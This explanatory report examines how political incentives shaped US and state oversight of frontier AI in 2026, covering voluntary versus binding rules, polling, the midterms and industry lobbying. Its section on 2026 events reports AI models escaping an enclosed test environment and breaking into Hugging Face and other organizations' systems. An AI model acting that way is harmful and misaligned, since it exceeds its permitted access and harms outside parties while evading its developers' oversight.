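# Political incentives shaping government oversight of frontier AI

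## What is government oversight of frontier AI, and who decides whether it is binding?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train these models, and policy documents call them developers. Government oversight is what public authorities do to find out what the models can do and to limit the harm they might cause. It ranges from laws with penalties, to voluntary cooperation by developers, to little more than the laws that apply to every business.

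To write "most capable" into a statute, legislators need a measurable threshold. They have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine legal and voluntary regimes, gives California's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, combined with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union's strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ operations. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would increase the number of models covered from three to about eighteen.

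A binding rule is a legal duty that a government can enforce with penalties or orders. The standard American example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is a small sum for these companies, but they are still legally required to comply.

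A voluntary framework is an agreed procedure that a developer may decline without breaking the law. The main federal example comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a model with advanced hacking abilities before "trusted partners" get access. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that, a month before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

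### Who holds which powers

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can tell the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a test, but it cannot by itself make it illegal for a company to publish a model. A new duty on private parties requires either a new act of Congress or an existing one that gives an agency the power to impose it. A licensing system would create such a duty, because releasing a model without a permit would be illegal. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary on the June order, argues that courts would immediately block a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the order invokes no statute, so the president gave up little by including the disclaimer.

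Presidents can also draw on older statutes, and this administration has done so. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes early drafts of the order that would have compelled developers to share their models. Some officials, including Vice President JD Vance, had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force disclosure. Neither idea was adopted. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in early July. By then, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, both Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the president's order as though it were mandatory. A framework that is voluntary in law can be much less voluntary in practice, at least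 while an official has some other power over the same company.

Appointed officials have only the powers that statutes and orders give them. The NSA director decides which models the June order covers. The Commerce secretary controls exports, and the attorney general can prosecute hacking under existing criminal law. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues "binding operational directives", but these apply to civilian federal agencies, not developers. None of these officials can require a developer to hand over an unreleased model simply because it is powerful.

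Congress could change that. It could mandate testing before release, create a licensing agency or require incident reports. It could also displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members, gave them a choice between continuing to rely on voluntary engagement and establishing federal requirements for testing. It warned that the voluntary approach would have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find anything. Five months later Congress had chosen neither course. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts in circulation in early December, some of them bipartisan, with no agreement on their core ideas or on preemption.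 The president could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

States can regulate developers that do business with their residents until Congress preempts their laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding, but an order cannot repeal a state statute. The European Union regulates models offered on its market, wherever the developer is based, and its AI Office can designate smaller models for the strictest duties.

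| Jurisdiction | What binds frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No statute specific to frontier AI; pre-release review is voluntary |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026: published safety framework, incident reports, civil penalties |
| New York | Nothing yet; the RAISE Act brings similar duties from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nothing yet; SB 315 brings similar duties from January 2027 and compulsory outside audits from 2028 |
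| European Union | AI Act: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, with fines available since August 2026 |

### The events that forced the question in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison reported that day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access so they could repair their own systems first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), those partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

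No official had ordered the restriction, and no federal law would have stopped a full release. Federal officials were reacting to a decision that a company had already made. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of large Wall Street firms to hear how exposed they were. Congressional staff got classified briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes a committee aide describing the briefings as "proactive engagement". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a possible order that would allow models to be released only after they had been "proven safe". The result, in June, was the voluntary framework.

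Worse incidents came to light in July. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, having escaped from an enclosed environment during internal testing. It later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs had identified itself as one of the affected firms. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) records that the company notified the organizations on 27 July, and that neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed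 anything. Meta also disclosed incidents of its own.

The government learned of the incident mostly from the victim and from newspapers. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its agent was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays the same sequence from Reuters' sources. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, and both accounts can be true if that discovery came late. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a Reuters report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Members of Congress had to ask in writing. On 31 July, ten days after the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a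 briefing, and a separate letter from Rep. Casar's office asked OpenAI when and how it had first learned of the incident.

The binding rules that did exist were of little help. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, up to mass death or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the Hugging Face breach arguably fits none of them. A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The final copy of the new federal framework, which the White House showed to companies in early August, had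 no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and that regulation covering every US frontier company would be the most effective way to do it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he meant allowing time for safeguards and outside checks, not halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) describes earlier calls by Anthropic in June and by Altman in late July, along with a petition from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies. Other executives,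 including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down the danger.

By mid-September, several of the firms that a binding rule would cover were asking for something like one, and the president was refusing. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said on 29 September that he "will never stifle the growth" of the technology. The same day, he and six company heads signed a one-page accord calling on each developer to adopt internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors.

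### Telling an incentive from a conviction

An official might reject rules that even some of the regulated companies want because supporting them could lose donors, votes or the president's favor, or bring blame for a slump in the stock market. The official might also think the rules would be bad policy. Both motives lead to the same vote and usually the same speech, since an official who is afraid of donors will talk about innovation as well. What officials say is therefore weak evidence of their motives. It is easier to tell the motives apart when the political consequences of supporting rules and the evidence about AI risk change independently.

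In May 2026, Trump put off signing the executive order, which officials had spent weeks negotiating. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. Fortune (2026) reported that the delay followed a last-minute push by phone from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, and that Trump explained it by a worry about dulling America's technological edge. He signed a compromise version less than two weeks later. Nothing new had been learned about Mythos, so political incentives seem to have influenced the delay. The callers also made an argument, and Trump may have been persuaded by it. But that seems less likely because Kratsios already held much the same view inside the White House, so the argument was hardly new and the change was in who was making it.

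Another check is to compare an official's stated objection with what the official does later. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly on the ground that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public false security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is also aimed at the largest models, and adds a revenue floor that narrows it further. A draft clause requiring the attorney general to report on dangerous smaller developers was dropped. The objection about size therefore probably did not decide the matter. SB 53 also left out SB 1047's compulsory audits and shutdown capability, the parts that industry had fought. Newsom may have sincerely thought those requirements too heavy, but that is a different objection from the one about false security.

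Standing by a position after it becomes unpopular is also decent evidence of conviction. Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it hypothetical. When Mission Local asked them about it after the July incidents, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets, and Khanna added that regulation belonged at the federal level. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply, which is at least consistent with a political calculation that turned out badly.

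In many cases, we won't be able to tell whether evidence or pressure caused a change of position, because the same event brings both. OpenAI, whose leadership had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would be explained either by what the company learned about its models from the July breach, or by the state attorney general's investigation and the bad press that followed.

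The motives for Trump's own shift in September are nearly as hard to separate. He had dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax" and on 10 September professed no concern about human extinction. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* notes that by the end of the month, weeks before the midterm elections, he was endorsing outside audits, and that more than seven in ten voters had told the Quinnipiac University poll they preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails. The most alarming evidence was two months old by then, which suggests that the election prompted the shift. But there had also been new warnings and further hacks, and the accord has no legal force. Trump had not moved on binding rules, although the polls gave him reason to. One would expect this equally from a president who really thinks regulation would hand the lead to China and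 from one who fears investors more than voters.

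## Do voters reward officials for regulating frontier AI?

The polls gave Trump a reason to accept binding rules only if voters would later reward him for accepting them or punish him for refusing. That is hard for any official to predict. People can tell a pollster that AI needs regulating without giving anything up, and most who say so also care about prices, immigration and who is president. Many surveys have found broad support for regulation among Americans, but there is little sign so far that this support decides many votes, at least when the issue is frontier models rather than data centers.

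### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about AI in several ways. The AP-NORC Center asked about the pace of development in a poll whose September 2026 results appear in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the same question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about the government's record, and the University of Maryland asked about specific policies, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll that made people choose between caution and speed.

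| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, in RCR Wireless | 30 July–7 August 2025; 1,202 adults | Should the government certify AI, checking for violations, security flaws and bias? | 79% in favor |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully |
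| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | September 2026; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

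Republicans share the worry, though perhaps less than they did. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was moving too fast. The two pollsters used different questions and samples, so the Republican drop may not be real. If it is, Trump's opposition to slowing down is an obvious possible cause.

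Most of these questions don't mention trade-offs. The regulation question, as printed in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), offers "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" but doesn't specify a rule or what people would give up for it. The Maryland researchers did give their respondents arguments on both sides. Between 59% and 69% agreed with statements against stifling innovation or in favor of letting industry lead, and 77% to 84% agreed that it was better to prevent harms than to react to them, so many people must have agreed with both.

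In September 2026, CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). It is hard to slow AI down and also outpace China, and an official who favors either goal can claim public support.

Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the December Fox poll, 28% said the technology industry itself should oversee it, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress therefore can't assume that the eight in ten voters who want caution also want Congress to oversee AI.

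### Opinion and salience

Voters can have an opinion on an issue without giving it much weight when they choose a candidate. Political scientists call that weight the issue's salience. Someone who wants strict testing of AI models but agrees with the Republican candidate on immigration and taxes will usually vote for the Republican, so the candidate loses no vote by opposing the tests. The Quinnipiac question about candidates who back stricter guardrails covered only that issue, whereas a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once.

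Voters rarely put AI near the top when they name issues unprompted. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters, from 6 to 12 July 2026. By a wide margin, voters most wanted congressional candidates to talk about economic issues, and many named prices in particular. In Wisconsin, Marquette University's pollsters found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

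Within AI, too, voters may worry most about something that frontier rules don't address. Voters leaned toward economic disruption when asked whether that or loss of human control worried them more, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. A law requiring developers to test for dangerous hacking skills, for example, doesn't help a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck.

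An issue can also fail to move votes because voters see no difference between the parties on it. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. An AP-NORC poll in September allowed other answers, and about 4 in 10 people said they trusted neither party. Two-thirds of Americans were also skeptical that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Voters who expect both candidates to fail at regulating AI have no reason to choose between them on that issue, however much they care about it.

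### Why prevention earns so little credit

Suppose a country has a 5% chance of a serious AI disaster each year. Nobody knows the real risk, so this figure is only for illustration. The chance of at least one disaster during a four-year term is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If a rule halves the yearly risk to 2.5%, the chance over the term falls to 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6%.

This rule could be very good for the country because it would cut the chance of a disaster over twenty years from 64% to 40%. The trade-off is worse for the official who passes it. The rule's costs are certain and start at once, but it prevents a disaster in only about 9 of every 100 terms. In more than 80, no disaster would have happened even without the rule. In almost 10, a disaster happens despite the rule, and voters can then blame the official for both the costs and the failure. After a term without a disaster, even a perfectly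 informed voter should think there is only about a 10% chance that the rule prevented one.

An official who cares only about re-election would therefore pass the rule only if a disaster would lose more than eleven times as many votes as the rule would. Political scientists use the term blame avoidance for choosing policies more to escape blame for losses than to win credit for gains, and here it favors doing nothing. But the calculation leaves out who would notice the rule's burdens. Few voters would notice or mind if a developer had to wait a month before releasing a model, though the developer and its investors would. So voters might barely punish the official for an AI rule, and most of the resistance would come from people with more at stake and more money.

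The best-known test of whether voters really neglect prevention uses natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined three kinds of records for more than 3,000 US counties: votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, and the damage done by storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood-control works and planning for hurricanes. Leaving out some extra controls, the equation they estimated was:

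*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error*

The county and year effects control for fixed differences between counties and for national conditions in each year. The estimate therefore comes from comparing each county with itself, between election cycles when it got more money and cycles when it got less. Spending is measured as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that a few very large payouts don't dominate the result.

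In the fuller of Healy and Malhotra's two main estimates, the coefficient on relief, β₂, was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and each additional vote corresponded to about $27,000 of relief. The coefficient on preparedness, β₃, was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no size above which voters began to reward preparedness projects. The damage itself did not significantly reduce the vote for the president's party, which makes the official's bargain in the example even worse, because it depends on voters punishing disasters.

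Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on disaster preparedness, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 saved per dollar spent. The savings continue into later cycles but shrink as levees and drains wear out. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total savings at about $15 per dollar. These are average returns, and the next project would presumably do less good than the ones already built. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

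This kind of regression cannot establish cause and effect. Relief money went disproportionately to counties that already supported the president's party, and controlling for the previous vote only partly corrects for this. The reasons for voters' behavior are even less certain. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so short-sightedness does not explain the pattern well. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra listed another possible reason, that voters cannot see a prevented disaster, but did not test it. If voters reward only direct payments, they are unlikely to reward officials for AI safety rules, which don't give them money.

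Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that people's votes show which policies they prefer. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, including majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government, while 20% would put relief first.

Gilens and colleagues then ran an experiment on candidate choice. Each respondent considered a governor seeking re-election who either had or had not raised spending on disaster prevention or disaster relief. Respondents were told that any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Raising prevention spending improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention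 and 1.5 for relief. To check whether people also supported prevention in real elections, the researchers looked up state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved 82% of those that legislatures had put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of legislature-referred general-election measures on all topics over a similar period.

Both studies could easily be right, because respondents in the experiment learned exactly what the governor had done, while few voters in a real election know how much anyone spent on drainage. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarizes research that traces opposition to misconceptions about the benefits rather than a lack of personal experience with disasters. Officials seem to be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite work showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents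 cared more about relief than prevention. An official who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters don't hear about it or reward it.

It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. Gilens and colleagues asked about natural and public health disasters, which everyone agrees happen, and the governor in their study had no opponent. A politician who passes an AI rule will face an opponent who says that the danger isn't real and that the rule helps China.

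A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts had called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" by January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including majorities in places that would get little of the protection. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to fading interest, which surely explains some of it, but the earlier question also produced a higher number because it allowed two answers. The AI breaches of July 2026 were a much weaker shock, since they hit technology companies rather than people's homes.

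### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. They based this on an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

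AI was the least salient of five issues in the national results from 79,668 voters reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026). The same 56% figure appears there for AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war and 73% for immigration enforcement. Respondents could call every issue major, so they did not have to weigh one against another. When exit pollsters asked voters to pick a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). The same two issues led the AP Voter Poll, which had about 80,000 respondents. About 4 in 10 said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*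 (2026).

A bigger problem is that "AI and data centers" combines two issues. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of superhuman software would give the same answer. Journalists have interpreted the result differently. Lau and colleagues took it as a mandate on AI, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported it as a finding about data centers, which 23% called crucial and 33% major. The 56% figure doesn't show how many people had frontier models in mind, and they could be a small minority.

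Voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). These voters may oppose data centers because they are the part of the AI industry that people can see and vote against.

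When voters could decide on data centers directly, they usually voted against them. Free Press Journal, citing Ballotpedia and CNBC, counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, more than half of them in Ohio. Voters went against the industry in every contest but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen uncounted. Ballot measures separate the issue from the choice of candidate, so a Republican can vote against a data center without voting for a Democrat. That matters because, in the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The measures concerned land, power and water near people's homes, however, and none of these contests included a comparable vote on pre-release testing of AI models.

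The races for office are harder to interpret. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia won governorships after campaigning partly on a pause in data-center construction, and Sherrod Brown made data centers a central issue in winning Ohio's Senate seat. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, but acknowledges that a strongly unfavorable national climate hurt Republicans. That makes it hard to tell how much the Democrats' positions on AI helped them win. Finding out would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who didn't. Before losing to Hinojosa, Texas governor Greg Abbott had changed course and announced that the state would stop issuing new data-center permits, which Hinojosa called a pause "in name only." Either voters gave Abbott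 no credit for changing his position late, or they were voting on other issues.

Only a few candidates had written AI laws, and their results were mixed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the House. So did Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's broader AI law and made that record central to his campaign. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June. The national swing against Republicans can't explain Bores's primary loss, but outside groups spent heavily for and against him, so his race doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the law either.

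Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, judged that AI decided few races, and the evidence supports that better than it supports a mandate for frontier rules. Officials may still act as though they had a mandate. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026), and legislators who think AI won or lost seats will act on that belief even if it is wrong. But candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, and new members could keep their promises on those issues without voting for any rules on frontier models.

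## How do AI companies influence what officials will do?

A rule for frontier AI would burden a handful of developers and protect millions of people. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake usually organizes better than a large group whose members each have a little, even if the large group has more to lose in total.

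Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing rule would cost each of six developers $100 million and spare each of 340 million Americans $10 in expected damage from cyberattacks. The country should want the rule, since it saves the public $3.4 billion and costs the industry $600 million. But a developer that can lower the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points gains $5 million on average, so it would willingly spend $2 million on lobbyists to do it. A citizen who gives $20 to a campaign for the rule loses money even if her donation alone gets it passed. If the rule passes, she also gets her $10 of protection whether she gives or not, so she may as well let other people pay, which economists call free riding. Companies can free ride too, but when there are only six, each one notices if another stops paying, and a single company may have enough at stake to fund the whole campaign.

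In 1971, the economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that organized industries want the state to subsidize them, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for their products. In return, they can supply the votes and money politicians need. The result is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public. A captured government may regulate too little, or it may regulate heavily in ways that hurt newcomers more than established firms. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking both outcomes.

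### Votes, information and access

Paying an official for a particular vote is bribery. The legal way to change votes with money is to change who holds office, or to make those in office afraid of losing it. This is the purpose of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Ordinary contributions to candidates seem to buy few votes. When Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of Congress in 2003, they found that in three out of four instances contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes, or had an effect in the opposite of the expected direction.

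Lobbyists also supply information. Legislators and their staff depend on it because they have little time and developers know more about their own models than anyone else does. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, describes White House aides who had to learn about AI on the job and asked people in the industry how things worked. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this dependence lets companies shape details such as the legal definition of a developer. Accurate information can still mislead by omission. For example, a company can correctly explain how long a test would delay a release without mentioning what the test might find.

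Access means getting an official to listen at all. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. The experiment measured meetings, not votes, so its result is consistent with the finding that contributions rarely change votes directly.

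Access is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal bill has to get through both houses and past the president, and opponents only have to stop it at one of those points, so a company that wants no federal law needs far fewer allies than one that wants a strict law. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the largest AI campaign network, reminded its rivals that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, NDTV Profit reported.

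### What the companies and their backers spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group POGO put the total at about $7.5 million in its investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition from tax law while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. By POGO's count, the total was 61% higher than a year earlier.

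Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, and *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million. All of these sums are tiny for the companies. Nvidia's spending was less than 0.0001% of its market value of about $6 trillion.

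Lobbying filings list the subjects that a company raised but not what it asked for. OpenAI's filings listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, and the company could have wanted more regulation or less on any of them. Anthropic, which has publicly asked for binding rules, outspent OpenAI on lobbying. That contradicts the head of one advocacy group, who told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

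Political donations are much larger. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Trump and groups affiliated with him, according to Hindustan Times, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom. Miller and colleagues found that over the whole election cycle, the Brockmans gave $50 million and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he has many interests besides AI.

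Two networks of super PACs focused on AI. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The table shows NDTV Profit's figures from just after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, other safety advocates |
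| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but counts only House and Senate races. Public First's lead in spending is consistent with Olson's argument, even though the group was supposed to speak for the large, unorganized side. Its money came from one company and some wealthy donors, so ordinary citizens were free riding, as Olson predicted. His argument is harder to reconcile with different parts of the industry spending millions against each other.

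The two networks are also closer on policy than their fight suggests. Both accept some guardrails, and according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, their biggest difference is over preemption of state laws.

Smaller groups also backed or opposed candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists four Senate candidates backed by the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, all of whom lost. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent $612,000 against a House candidate in North Carolina who also lost. Leading the Future had backed her in her primary.

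### Why a win record shows little

About 85% of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won their races. To measure the money's effect, you would have to subtract the races they would have won without it. If each candidate had an 85% chance to begin with, about 41 would have won anyway, and the money would not have added any wins. Many did have good chances, because the network put much of its money into safe seats.

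Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are already likely to win. This spending may also earn the winners' gratitude, which is probably more useful to the group than a high win rate.

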